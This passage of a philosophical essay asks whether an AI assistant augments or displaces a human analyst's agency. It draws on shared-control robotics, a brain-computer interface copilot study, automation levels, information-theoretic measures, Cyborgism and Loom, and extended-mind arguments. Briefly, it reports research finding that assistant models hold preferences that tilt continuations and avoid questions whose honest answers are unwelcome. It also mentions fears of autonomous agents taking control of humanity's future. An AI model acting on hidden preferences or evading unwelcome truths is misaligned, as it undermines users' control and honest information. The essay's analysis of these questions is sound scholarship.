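The lottery is the only one of these rules that passes authority evenly, and it does so only over many streets. On any one street, either Mara's verdict or the AI's settles the whole matter. The averaging rule passes authority abruptly, however slowly its weight changes. An engineer can also make the weight itself jump. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes switching control as ordinary blending with a step function for the weight. So a smooth change in how much the AI contributes does not show whether control passes smoothly or abruptly. To find out, we need to know the rule that turns contributions into a result, and what would happen when the person and the machine disagree.

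A high weight on the machine's input doesn't show that the person has lost control of the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students control a robot arm to grasp one of two objects by moving their own arms. In a "timid" mode, the machine's weight rose with its confidence but stopped short of full control. In an "aggressive" mode, the machine took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The experimenters gave the robot the correct target in half the tasks, and in the others it initially predicted the wrong one. The aggressive mode was faster for every user when the robot was right and the task was hard, but much slower when the robot was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive mode saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases.

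In the aggressive mode, some students followed the robot's motion without realising that they were not in control, because it was doing what they intended. When it headed for the wrong object, they pushed back, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. These students still chose the object, while the robot determined the path. Eight people are too small a sample to establish how common this is, but their experience shows that a machine's input can be given heavy weight without the machine deciding the goal.

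### A copilot for a brain-computer interface

A later experiment combined a person's intention with a machine's inference on a task where the person badly needed help. A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a device. Electrodes on the scalp avoid surgery, but their signal is so noisy that moving a cursor with them is slow and frustrating. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) added AI "copilots" to such an interface. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). They tested three healthy people and one man with a spinal cord injury who could not move his legs. He steered the cursor by trying to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or by keeping still.

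The cursor copilot was a neural network that received only the cursor's position and the velocity decoded from the brain signals. It had information on the nine possible target positions, but not on which one the person was supposed to reach. It estimated the likely targets from the movement so far and pulled the cursor towards them, much as electric charges would. In the 2024 version, the cursor's velocity was literally a blend of 0.6 times the decoded velocity and 0.3 times the copilot's, though these weights don't add up to one.

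According to a review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast with the copilot, and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast. In the 2024 version, people got the cursor to the target largely by themselves, and the copilot helped to keep it there. The copilot did not significantly shorten the time people took to reach a target, but it cut the median time they then needed to settle on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

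A second copilot, used with a robot arm, switched control between the person and the AI instead of blending their commands as the first did. A camera located coloured blocks and crosses on a table, and the arm picked up a block automatically when it came within 2.54 centimetres. When asked to move one named block to one named cross, the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The healthy participants went from 25 successes in 80 trials to 63. In a longer task with four blocks, in which people could correct their mistakes, the paralysed man eventually got 93 per cent of the blocks to the right place. In one early trial, however, the arm failed to pick up the block he needed next and took a different one.

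This is clearly a performance gain, and there is a good case that it is also augmentation. The man intended to move a particular block, and with the copilot his intention determined where it went. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), said that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user", though he stressed that the study included only one patient. The researchers had tested two other people with spinal injuries for a day but stopped because their brain signals were too hard to decode for the chosen movements.

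But the experimenters assigned the targets, so the study tested whether people could carry out a goal, not whether they could choose one. Every goal they had was also on the copilot's list. Someone who wanted to leave the cursor in an empty part of the screen would have had to work against the copilot's pull. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sharing control may reduce a user's autonomy, and say their system becomes an ordinary interface in tasks without set goals, such as free drawing. Thinking with an AI is often more like free drawing. In BRAID, Mara doesn't have a finished recommendation for the AI to infer from her first few words, and she may adopt the AI's guess as her own recommendation.

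*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) describes a more cautious rule. At each step, the software replaces the person's action with the copilot's only if the copilot's would be better under every goal the person might have. An assistant built this way would correct Mara's arithmetic, since a miscounted crash record harms any recommendation she might want to make. It would not change her ranking of injuries above delays, because whether a different ranking would be better depends on what she values. To apply the rule, designers need a list of possible goals and a way to score actions against each one, which are much easier to supply for moving a cursor than for making decisions about a street.

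### Levels of automation

Designers of cockpits and control rooms usually describe a handover as a series of levels. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, sets out a widely used scale of ten. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At the next three levels it offers a full set of options, then a shorter list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless she vetoes it within a limited time. Above that, it acts first and tells her afterwards, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores her.

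The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the person does nothing, though it looks no bigger than the other steps. If Mara goes on holiday, the recommendation waits for her at level 5 but goes to the council at level 6. An analyst who always reads the draft in time might not notice the change in her authority until she fell behind, perhaps months later.

Parasuraman and colleagues also separate four functions that a machine can take over, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. APPROVE might put the first two near the top of the scale and the last near the bottom, so no single level would describe it. A person and a robot can divide work this way too. Hagenow and colleagues count ten papers on divisible control, in which, for example, the person moves a robot arm while the machine keeps it aligned.

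### The argument from small handovers

When Mara writes with an AI, nobody has a weight to set, so the case for interpolation usually rests on an argument. The argument again uses the series of Maras who each leave one more choice to the AI, and it assumes that a recommendation consists of a thousand small choices, such as which study to cite or which objection to answer first.

1. The Mara who makes all thousand choices has full agency over the recommendation.
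2. If one Mara in the series has agency over the recommendation, so does the next, because one small choice cannot make the difference.
3. The Mara who has handed over all thousand choices has no agency over it.

Each premise is plausible, but they cannot all be true. If we start from the first and apply the second a thousand times, we conclude that the last Mara has agency, which contradicts the third premise. This is a version of the sorites, the ancient puzzle about how many grains one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. A defender of interpolation wants to keep what is right in all three premises, so they must explain what is wrong with the second.

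The most natural answer is that agency comes in degrees. If every choice counted equally, Mara would lose a thousandth of her agency with each handover and all of it after a thousand. The second premise wrongly treats agency as something she either has or lacks, but it seems true because each handover changes so little.

I think this is roughly right about agency, but it does not show that Mara's handover is gradual. The handover is gradual only if every step is small, and a choice that takes up little of the text can have a large effect on the result. Deciding whether injuries come before delays may take one sentence, but it could determine whether the street closes. If that is choice 613, Mara loses more by handing it over than by handing over the previous 612. The second premise is then false at that step, which anyone can find by changing the order of injuries and delays and seeing whether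 the conclusion changes.

Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think vague words like "heap" have exact boundaries that nobody can know. If this is true of "agency", there is a last Mara who has it, and the second premise fails at exactly one step. This view keeps ordinary logic intact, but it is hard to believe that choosing between two equally good studies could end someone's agency. Mara also could not use a boundary she can't locate. The boundaries that matter in practice are often easy to find, such as a veto deadline or the weight at which the AI's judgment starts to decide an averaged verdict.

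The argument also assumes a single series of Maras, but she could hand over her choices in many different orders. Two analysts might each have given up five hundred choices. One has handed over the searching and the wording, but still weighs the considerations and draws the conclusion. The other has done the reverse. Counting choices puts them at the same point in the series, although the first has much more say over the street. Separating the dimensions therefore explains much that a single scale hides. The puzzle remains, though, because we can still ask how many considerations the AI may weigh before the weighing is no longer Mara's.

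At that point, the best answer may be that there is no fact of the matter. Even if we knew who wrote and changed every sentence, and why, there might be nothing further to discover about whether the recommendation was "really" the analyst's. Any precise definition of agency would draw a line somewhere in the middle, but the way people use the word doesn't settle which definition to choose. The council may still need a line, for instance to decide who has to defend the recommendation in public, and it can adopt one. It might require the analyst to explain the ranking of injuries and delays without looking at the draft. This rule would be partly arbitrary, like a voting age, but it would still distinguish well between clear cases.

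The two ends of the series are still different, just as noon is different from midnight even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night. So it is a mistake to say that Mara's agency must survive because nobody can say when it ended, or that the first suggestion she accepted must have destroyed it.

### Replacing a person and replacing her judgement

Philosophers have used similar series to think about what a person is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a range of operations. At one end surgeons change nothing, and at the other they destroy his body and build a replica of the actress Greta Garbo from new matter. In between, they replace more and more of his cells, making the result less like him and more like Garbo in both mind and body. It is hard to believe that a few cells could make the difference between his surviving and his dying. Parfit concludes that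 in the middle cases "Would that be me?" has no determinate answer. He thinks what matters is psychological connection, which can hold to any degree.

Parfit's conclusion suggests that it is better to ask which of Mara's reasons still affect the recommendation, and how strongly, than whether the recommendation is still hers. But Parfit's surgeons change the person, whereas every Mara in the series can have the same values and differ only in how much those values affect the recommendation. She can therefore compare the draft with what she thinks and take a choice back from the AI, which someone halfway to becoming Greta Garbo could not do. Mara's case would be closer to Parfit's if years of working with the AI changed her values.

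In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves as before and describes her experiences in the same words. If she were no longer conscious at the end, her experience would have to vanish at a single replacement or fade along the way. Vanishing at a single replacement seems arbitrary. If her experience faded, she would sincerely report a vivid red while experiencing only a dull trace of it, and she would be wrong about her own experience even though her reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the silicon version would be conscious too.

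Chalmers's argument doesn't show that Mara's agency would survive if an AI took over her choices one at a time, because it depends on each chip doing what the neuron did. An ordinary AI assistant doesn't copy Mara in this way. It has its own tendencies, and if it ranks delays first where she would have ranked injuries first, the comparison with the neurons already fails. The chips also preserve how she responds to evidence, so new crash figures that would have changed her mind still change it, which isn't guaranteed with the assistant. Chalmers's conclusion is also about consciousness, and a person could remain fully conscious while signing whatever she received.

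### An AI trained to imitate Mara

Mara's case is much harder to distinguish from that of Chalmers's chips if the AI does copy her. Suppose developers train a model on everything she has written, every draft she has rejected and her reasons for rejecting it, until it chooses as she would. It could then take over her thousand choices one by one, and no replacement would change the recommendation.

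The first difficulty is accuracy. If the copy matches Mara on 98 per cent of choices and its errors are independent, the chance that it matches her on 200 choices in a row is 0.98 to the power of 200, or just under 2 per cent. Most of the mismatches would be harmless, but they are likely to occur where her past work is a poor guide and the council most needs her judgement, such as on a street with a hospital when she has never dealt with one before.

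Suppose the copy never makes a mistake about Mara as she was when it was trained. On Tuesday she talks to a parent at the crossing and comes to care more about whether children can walk to school alone. If the copy has no information about this change, on Wednesday it will still recommend what she would have recommended on Monday. We can test for this by changing her reasons and seeing whether its recommendation changes too. If it doesn't, the copy is preserving what she used to think, and her present reasons no longer affect the decision.

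In the hardest version, the AI follows every change in Mara's mind and passes the test each time. This is hard to call displacement, since the AI has no reasons that compete with hers and the result depends on her values as closely as it ever did. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot, which moves according to a prediction of what the user wants, is a simpler, related case. Mara does lose the activity of working out the recommendation, which matters more on some of the previous section's accounts than on others. Someone who holds that agency lies in having one's plans and values carried out may think she has lost nothing important. On Callard's account she has lost a good deal, because people often find out what they value by struggling with a case. If Mara skips the work that would have changed her mind, the copy has no change to follow.

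A copy of this kind might also worsen the human input it depends on. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, users moved less precisely when the robot was aggressive, which made their intentions harder to predict. If Mara stops writing careful drafts because the copy writes them, the developers soon have only the copy's drafts to train it on.

### Moving back and forth

Real partnerships can move back and forth, while the argument from small handovers runs only from a Mara who decides everything to one who decides nothing. According to Lin, teams can jump from the Directed mode to the Partnership mode during a breakthrough and retreat to the Directed mode when the stakes are high. Exploring an idea and checking it suit different arrangements, so Mara might braid her first draft with an AI and then go back to consulting it before she commits herself.

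Robotics engineers deliberately design systems in which control can shift either way between person and machine. Under the rule in *BlenDAgger* (2026), an operator who intervenes gains more control when her commands diverge from the machine's, when the machine is uncertain, or when she pushes harder. Disagreement therefore gives her more authority, whereas a safeguard against unsafe commands would reduce it. The best arrangement depends on who is likely to be right. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash, and grabs the wheel. A system that gives her full control then could cause the accident she is trying to avoid.

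Handing authority to an AI is less worrying if the person can take it back, and an analyst who regularly takes back whole tasks has good evidence that she still can. But working with the AI can change a person in ways that taking back the tasks doesn't undo. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a household robot that makes very good coffee and terrible tea, whose owner might settle for coffee more and more often. They offer this as a possibility for researchers to study, since most of the experiments they reviewed last less than an hour. In the blending rule, the weight on the machine could return to zero after a year, but by then the person's own command could have moved towards the machine's. For example, Mara could switch the AI off, write the next recommendation herself, and still put traffic delays first.

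## Keeping control by selecting from what an AI writes

Some AI safety researchers think a person can leave nearly all the writing to a model and still be the only one in control. *Cyborgism*, which Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus published in 2023, proposed using language models this way to speed up AI safety research. Kees and janus expected autonomous AI agents to take control of humanity's future unless people coordinated to prevent it. They did not want to hasten this by building research assistants with goals, so they wanted people to set the goals while models wrote the text.

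### The argument for human control

Most steps in anyone's thinking follow from habit, association or whatever came just before. Kees and janus propose that a thinker is an agent because her preferences affect the course of her thinking at critical points, and these many small nudges together give it a direction.

1. An agent is directing a line of thought when the agent's preferences coordinate it by affecting its path at critical points.
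2. A model that only predicts text has no such preferences.
3. If a person works with such a model and she alone steers, only her preferences coordinate the thought.
4. So the agency of the pair is hers.

The second premise is about base models, which only continue text and have no training as assistants. Kees and janus compare prompting one to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball follows strict laws and has no goal, but its path gets harder to predict the further it rolls. They thought that training a model as an assistant made it more goal-directed and let preferences that nobody could inspect shape everything it wrote. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to the idea, adds that even a system that only answers questions might "smuggle in" some features of an agent.

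The argument shows at most that no second agent is steering. The ground has no preferences either, but it determines where the ball goes if nobody touches it. Similarly, a base model's tendency to put delays first determines the order if Mara doesn't intervene. So the second premise rules out a transfer of agency to the model but not a loss of agency. Mara keeps control only if she intervenes at the points that matter and can change what happens there.

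### Loom

In 2020 janus began spending hours a day with GPT-3, an early large language model, through a text-adventure game. The first continuation was usually much worse than the best of several, so janus built a tool that displayed up to a dozen side by side, and later a program called Loom, which stores a text as a tree. The user can generate several continuations from any point, pick one and carry on, or go back to an earlier point and start another branch. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described a writing interface of this kind and called language models "multiverse generators".

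At each branching point, janus generated from a few continuations to more than a hundred, chose one, and usually branched again within a paragraph. This is like BRAID but with very little typing, since janus sometimes typed half a sentence or a single word but contributed mostly by choosing. The largest tree came to about 10,000 pages.

According to janus, choosing among branches was enough to steer the text anywhere without writing a word, although a person could control only so many features at once. In one story, janus kept choosing branches that promised a revelation about a better interface, and the model eventually produced an operating manual for an imaginary "Loom of Time". The later program was named after the manual, but janus had not chosen for the revelation to take that form. This is one enthusiast's testimony, and janus conceded that GPT-3 had not been much direct help with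 safety research.

### What twenty choices can settle

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If Mara picks one of 8 continuations, she supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 20 such choices supply at most 60 bits. Suppose the finished text has 2,000 tokens and carries 3 bits per token, or 6,000 bits. Mara has supplied at most 1 per cent of that information.

The figure of 3 bits per token is an assumption. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, put fluent model-written prose at about one nat, or 1.4 bits, per token. That rate would roughly double Mara's share to 2 per cent. But she supplies 3 bits per choice only if she is equally likely to pick any of the eight. If she takes the first one nine times out of ten and spreads her other picks evenly, she supplies about 0.75 bits per choice, or 15 in total.

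A share this small can still determine the conclusion, because determining a conclusion takes far less information than determining the wording. Whether to close the street is a yes-or-no question. Even if the model, left alone, would recommend closure in just one draft out of 1,024, Mara needs only 10 bits to get that recommendation, provided she can use them in the right places.

Branching lets her do this. Suppose that a draft recommends closure when it takes a favourable turn at five points, and that a quarter of the possible continuations at each point take it. If she generated eight complete drafts, the chance that any of them recommended closure would be only 0.8 per cent. If she instead chose from eight continuations at each point, she would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a favourable one each time, and a 59 per cent chance of finding one at all five. With branches every 100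 tokens, she reads about 16,000 tokens either way. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which offers guidance on using AI in information theory, makes the related point that even a short lemma may deserve prominent credit if it removes the main obstacle to a theorem.

Selection fails if the option Mara needs never appears. If one continuation in a thousand mentions early-morning deliveries, she will probably read all 160 continuations in an afternoon without seeing one that does, and would do better to type the idea herself. Selection also fails if she chooses on the wrong basis. If she makes twenty choices by how lively the sentences are, she might supply 60 bits about style and none about the street. She also has to recognise a critical point when she reaches it, which is difficult in BRAID because she starts without a settled view.

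In APPROVE, signing or rejecting a single draft supplies at most 1 bit of information. If Mara signs 95 per cent of drafts, she supplies about 0.29 bits per draft on average. She can stop a bad closure by rejecting the draft, but to explain what was wrong with it she has to send it back with written instructions, which supply more information.

The count also doesn't measure whether a choice was good. A colleague who knows that Mara always puts injuries first learns nothing new when Mara picks the continuation that does so, although her choice may still determine the result.

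### Empowerment

Counting the bits Mara supplied in one afternoon does not show how much she could have changed. Researchers call that potential influence "empowerment". *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. Applied to a person, it is usually the channel capacity from her actions to later states of the world:

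empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the person's action, S is the later state, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, including ways she would never use. If each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of different results she can produce. Eight buttons that produce eight different recommendations give Mara 3 bits. If all eight lead to closure, she has 0 bits.

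Empowerment counts every kind of influence equally, including kinds Mara doesn't care about. A program that always recommends closure but offers a thousand fonts gives her about 10 bits, while one that lets her decide only whether the street closes gives her 1. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant trained to maximise empowerment can prefer the first program. Measuring the mutual information between her goal and the outcome doesn't solve the problem. If the software closed the street whenever she wanted it open and opened it whenever she wanted it closed, the outcome would reveal her goal perfectly, but she would never get what she wanted. They argue that guaranteeing she can get what she wants requires measuring how likely she is to achieve each goal she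 might have.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used empowerment to train a coding assistant. They used a language model to find predictable stretches of programs that people had written. They then trained the assistant to write such stretches and stop where the next step became uncertain, leaving that decision to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They also accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, and it made 38 per cent fewer of them.

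An assistant that stops at critical points is close to what Kees and janus wanted. But the method treats a point as critical when the model can't easily predict what comes next, which may not be where the person's values matter most. If nearly every transport report puts delays first, that order is easy to predict, so an assistant trained this way would follow it without stopping.

### Measuring a person's share of a text

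Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, used mutual information to score how much of a finished text came from the person. They compute how surprising the text is to a language model without the person's input, I(y), and how surprising it is with that input, I(y|x). The human contribution is the fraction of the surprise that the input removes:

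contribution = 1 − I(y|x) / I(y)

If a text carries 100 units of surprise without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 60 per cent. As expected, scores were lower when people supplied a summary instead of a full draft, and lower still when they supplied only a title. The scores matched human judgements on 96 per cent of 1,500 pairs, though Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than a tenth. In real chatbot conversations, one editing request scored 92.86 per cent and one creative-writing request 16.14 per cent.

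The score can greatly misstate who contributed what. Amin and colleagues asked models to copy eight random codes from the prompt into a news article. The codes are almost impossible to guess without the prompt and almost certain with it, so they raise the score a lot but add nothing to the article. A request with only a title and the codes scored higher than one that supplied the article's key ideas. For one model, the same articles averaged 85 per cent human when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15 per cent when it had the prompt without the codes. An evaluator also cannot tell from a transcript whether the person wrote the prompt or pasted it from another AI. Amin and colleagues prove that, if both are possible, any method that uses only the transcript will, in the worst case, be wrong by at least half the contribution in question.

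The score also misses selection, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge can be a significant creative contribution. Mara's 20 choices don't count at all if her opening line is the only recorded input. Logging them would add about 1 per cent, even if they had decided whether the street closes. The score therefore isn't good evidence of displacement when it's low or of augmentation when it's high.

### Objections to steering by selection

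The most obvious objection is that Mara can choose only from what the model offers. She can reply that she can also ask for more continuations, edit one, or write her own. This reply works fairly well for base models, whose continuations vary widely, but less well for assistants. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated how many next tokens are plausible at each step. Training a model as an assistant cut that number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. In those cases, a token carries about a quarter of a bit instead of 3.6 bits, so eight continuations may begin almost identically.

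Yang and colleagues also found that the number of plausible next tokens usually falls as a text gets longer, and that unexpected input can raise it again. So Mara should guide the text early, and writing a surprising half-sentence herself may help her more than asking for eight more continuations.

Kees and janus also acknowledge that making a tool more useful tends to make it more like an agent. In their example, better fins and finer aiming improve a missile only up to a point, because the wind is unpredictable. Eventually the best improvement is a computer that steers the missile to the target. They hoped to find uses for language models that avoided this trade-off. Since then, developers have mostly built agents that can work alone for long periods instead. Mara could still work by selecting from what an AI writes, but she would give up much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

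Steering also leaves a record of each context, the options and the one the person chose. Developers can train a model on these records to make the choices itself. Kees and janus warn that this will always be tempting, yet janus's list of promising next steps includes training custom models on a user's own interactions. The record doesn't change who steered the text it came from, but the next text may come from a model that has learned to choose as Mara did, which is the problem of the copy discussed earlier.

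Kees and janus also admit that their central idea is unfinished. They write that there is a "significant risk" of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because many of their intuitions about agency are neither formalised nor well understood. In the comments, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger mainly objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg she becomes part of. Another commenter suggested that failure might look like new goals that neither the person nor the machine started with. Kees and janus don't allow for this, because they assume that the preferences steering the work belong to either the person or the machine. Formal definitions might help, but so would a practical test, such as giving the same model to someone with different values and comparing the texts.

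### Whether current models have preferences

Most models people use in 2026 are trained assistants or agents. Kees and janus never claimed the second premise held for such models, so it needs checking again.

It still looks plausible that base models have no preferences about values. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested three of them on multiple-choice questions about values, and each picked the first option at least 94.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because a model that has never learned the answer format might do the same even if it had preferences.

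Nguyen (2026) used a better test in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*. A user writes that a coin flip will decide whether the AI must do a harmless task or a harmful one, and the text breaks off just before the result. The model then predicts what the user will type next. Most base models gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds, but most of the assistants gave the harmless task better odds. Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized assistant, gave the harmless task a probability of about 83 per cent.

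This is directly relevant to BRAID because the models were predicting the user's words, not their own replies. If an assistant's preferences affect how it continues Mara's sentences, she isn't choosing from neutral predictions of what she might say. Removing the chat format wouldn't reliably help, since Nguyen also found the tilt in plain text. In one family of models with published training stages, the tilt appeared when developers trained the model on better and worse chat replies.

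Nguyen suggests that the model may still be a neutral predictor playing an assistant character who also influences text outside its own lines, or that training may have given the predictor itself preferences. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) favours the first kind of explanation, in which a model learns to simulate many characters and later training brings out and refines one of them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds evidence that this character comes mainly from helpful human characters already in base models. Even a base model may therefore follow a character's preferences while writing in that character's voice.

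Other experiments have found that models prefer some kinds of work to others. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models tended to choose explaining concepts over making ethical judgements, and they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the asker. These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which asked models to compare outcomes but not to act on their answers, had already found that larger models' preferences were more consistent. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models often weighted identical investment portfolios differently when their labels or positions changed, so some apparent preferences may be effects of how the options are presented.

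Some of these preferences affect what a model chooses. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a pattern of internal activity that predicted which tasks a model would pick. When they strengthened or weakened the pattern in one model, its choices changed. Kees and janus said that an agent has preferences that causally affect the path, so it is no longer safe to assume the second premise for assistants.

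These experiments don't show that the assistant is steering Mara's recommendation. None of them tested views about streets, and a preference for harmless tasks may have no bearing on whether this street closes. But a consistent preference is harder to correct by selection than a base model's variable habits, because it can affect all eight continuations at once. If all eight put delays first, Mara has to write a different order herself. With an agent, she may not see any continuations before the draft is finished. To steer it in Kees and janus's sense, she would have to work out beforehand which of its decisions are critical and have it stop and ask her about them.

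## Whether the AI can become part of the person's own thinking

Asking whether Mara or the AI steers a recommendation assumes they are two separate thinkers. Some philosophers believe a tool can become part of its user's mind. If the AI has become part of Mara's mind, its work is also hers, and it is hard to see how it could have displaced her.

### The extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with the game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to see whether a shape will fit, as well as to move it into position. If an implant in the player's brain rotated the image instead, most people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why the button should count differently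 just because it is outside the skull.

"The Extended Mind" (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) proposes the parity principle, which says that a part of the world is part of a person's thinking when it does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, too, can extend beyond the brain. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, remembers the address. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

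Four features of the case make this plausible:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers considered the first three criteria crucial but the fourth arguable, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. They thought the Internet of 1998 would probably fail several of these criteria for most people. But another person, such as a secretary or a collaborator, could sometimes serve the same role as the notebook.

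The philosopher Brie Gertler separates their claim about processing from their more controversial claim about beliefs. The claim about processing could cover an AI that works out traffic flows for Mara, but only the claim about beliefs would imply that she already believes what is in a file the AI keeps for her.

### From extended thinking to extended agency

Applied to Mara, the case against displacement would go like this:

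1. If something outside the head does the work of a thinking process and is suitably coupled to a person, it is part of that person's thinking.
2. The AI does such work for Mara and is suitably coupled to her.
3. So the AI's work on the recommendation is part of Mara's thinking.
4. Whatever a person's own thinking settles, the person settles by her own reasons, plans and values.
5. So Mara settles the recommendation, and the AI has displaced nothing.

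Clark and Chalmers defended something close to the first premise. They also wrote that agents themselves are "spread into the world", but this describes what an agent is made of and does not establish the fourth premise. That premise is false even of ordinary brains, since Frankfurt's unwilling addict is at odds with a craving inside his own head, as people can be with a habit or a phobia.

An extended mind could contain the same kind of conflict. Even if the AI's tendency to put delays first is part of Mara's mind, that does not make it express her values. It would resemble a habit she would disown if she noticed it, and it would still produce a recommendation that her considered ranking of injuries above delays would have ruled out.

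Displacement might be more serious if the AI is part of the person's mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If Mara's assistant is part of her mind and an update quietly changes what it prioritizes, the developer has altered part of her.

Some supporters of extended cognition accept that tight coupling can reduce a person's agency. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues for "AI-extended agency", in which human purposes and the workings of algorithms become entangled. Noller also discusses three critics of the usual optimism. Slaby describes "mind invasion", in which technology and institutions shape people's feelings and actions from outside. Aagaard points to people who act against their better judgement when a device draws them in. Haraldsen observes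 that companies design many digital tools to serve interests that conflict with the user's, which was not true of older aids such as the art of memory. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, use extended cognition to argue that generative AI may reduce students' own thinking by substituting for it.

### A notebook that writes its own entries

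Clark applied the idea to generative AI in a 2025 essay, *Extending minds with generative AI*. He argued that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that working with AI continues the practice. He advised people to get better at judging what to trust and when. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clark, Smart and Clowes also see a convergence between the extended mind and language models that retrieve material from an external store before answering. If that store held Mara's own notes, it would be quite close to Otto's notebook.

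Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole approach rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The mistake is to infer that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it interacts closely with the thinker. To illustrate it, they ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and give Clark's answer as "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Similarly, Mara may write badly without her morning coffee, but that doesn't make the coffee part of her thinking about the street.

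Clark (2006) replied that a pencil can be part of a larger system that thinks without thinking by itself, just as a single neuron can. This answers the joke well, but it leaves open which couplings count. The coffee changes how well Mara reasons, whereas Otto's notebook gives him something to reason with. An AI that writes arguments is much more like the notebook in this respect, but far more goes on inside it than inside a pencil. The more its internal processing resembles thinking, the easier it becomes to regard the AI as a second thinker instead of a part of Mara.

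A notebook only keeps what someone wrote, while a language model also composes answers. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) compares working with such a system to shaping clay that has begun to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. The paper also discusses a smart racket that corrects a player's stroke. The player may feel completely at one with the racket, even though it adjusts the movement at a scale the player isn't fully aware of.

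Producing something new does not by itself rule the model out as part of Mara's thinking, because her brain constantly produces sentences she has never considered, and those are hers. But her brain's sentences come from her own history and concerns, while the model's come mostly from other people's writing and its developers' training. The model is also less consistent than a notebook. Otto finds 53rd Street every time he looks, but Mara may get two different answers to the same question. If the AI's unread output counted as her belief, as Otto's notebook entries count as his, she would already believe a crash figure that the AI had invented and she had not yet seen. Clark and Chalmers ask whether people believe what is on a page before they read it, and say that such questions may have no categorical answer. But Mara does not seem to believe an invented figure in a draft she has not read.

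### The endorsement dilemma

Otto trusts his notebook without checking it against a map. Margondai and colleagues point out that language models are often overconfident, so users should not accept their output automatically. This creates a dilemma, because users who check the output aren't relying on the model as Otto relies on his notebook, while users who don't check it may accept its mistakes.

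The AI meets one of the main conditions for being part of Mara's mind if she automatically accepts what it writes. But an analyst who defers to the AI uncritically also accepts its output automatically, and Margondai and colleagues call such acceptance the dominant failure of human-AI teams in experiments. If Mara checks each claim and rejects some, she is using her own judgement but treating the AI as a source, and they describe a model used well in this way as "consulted, not extended".

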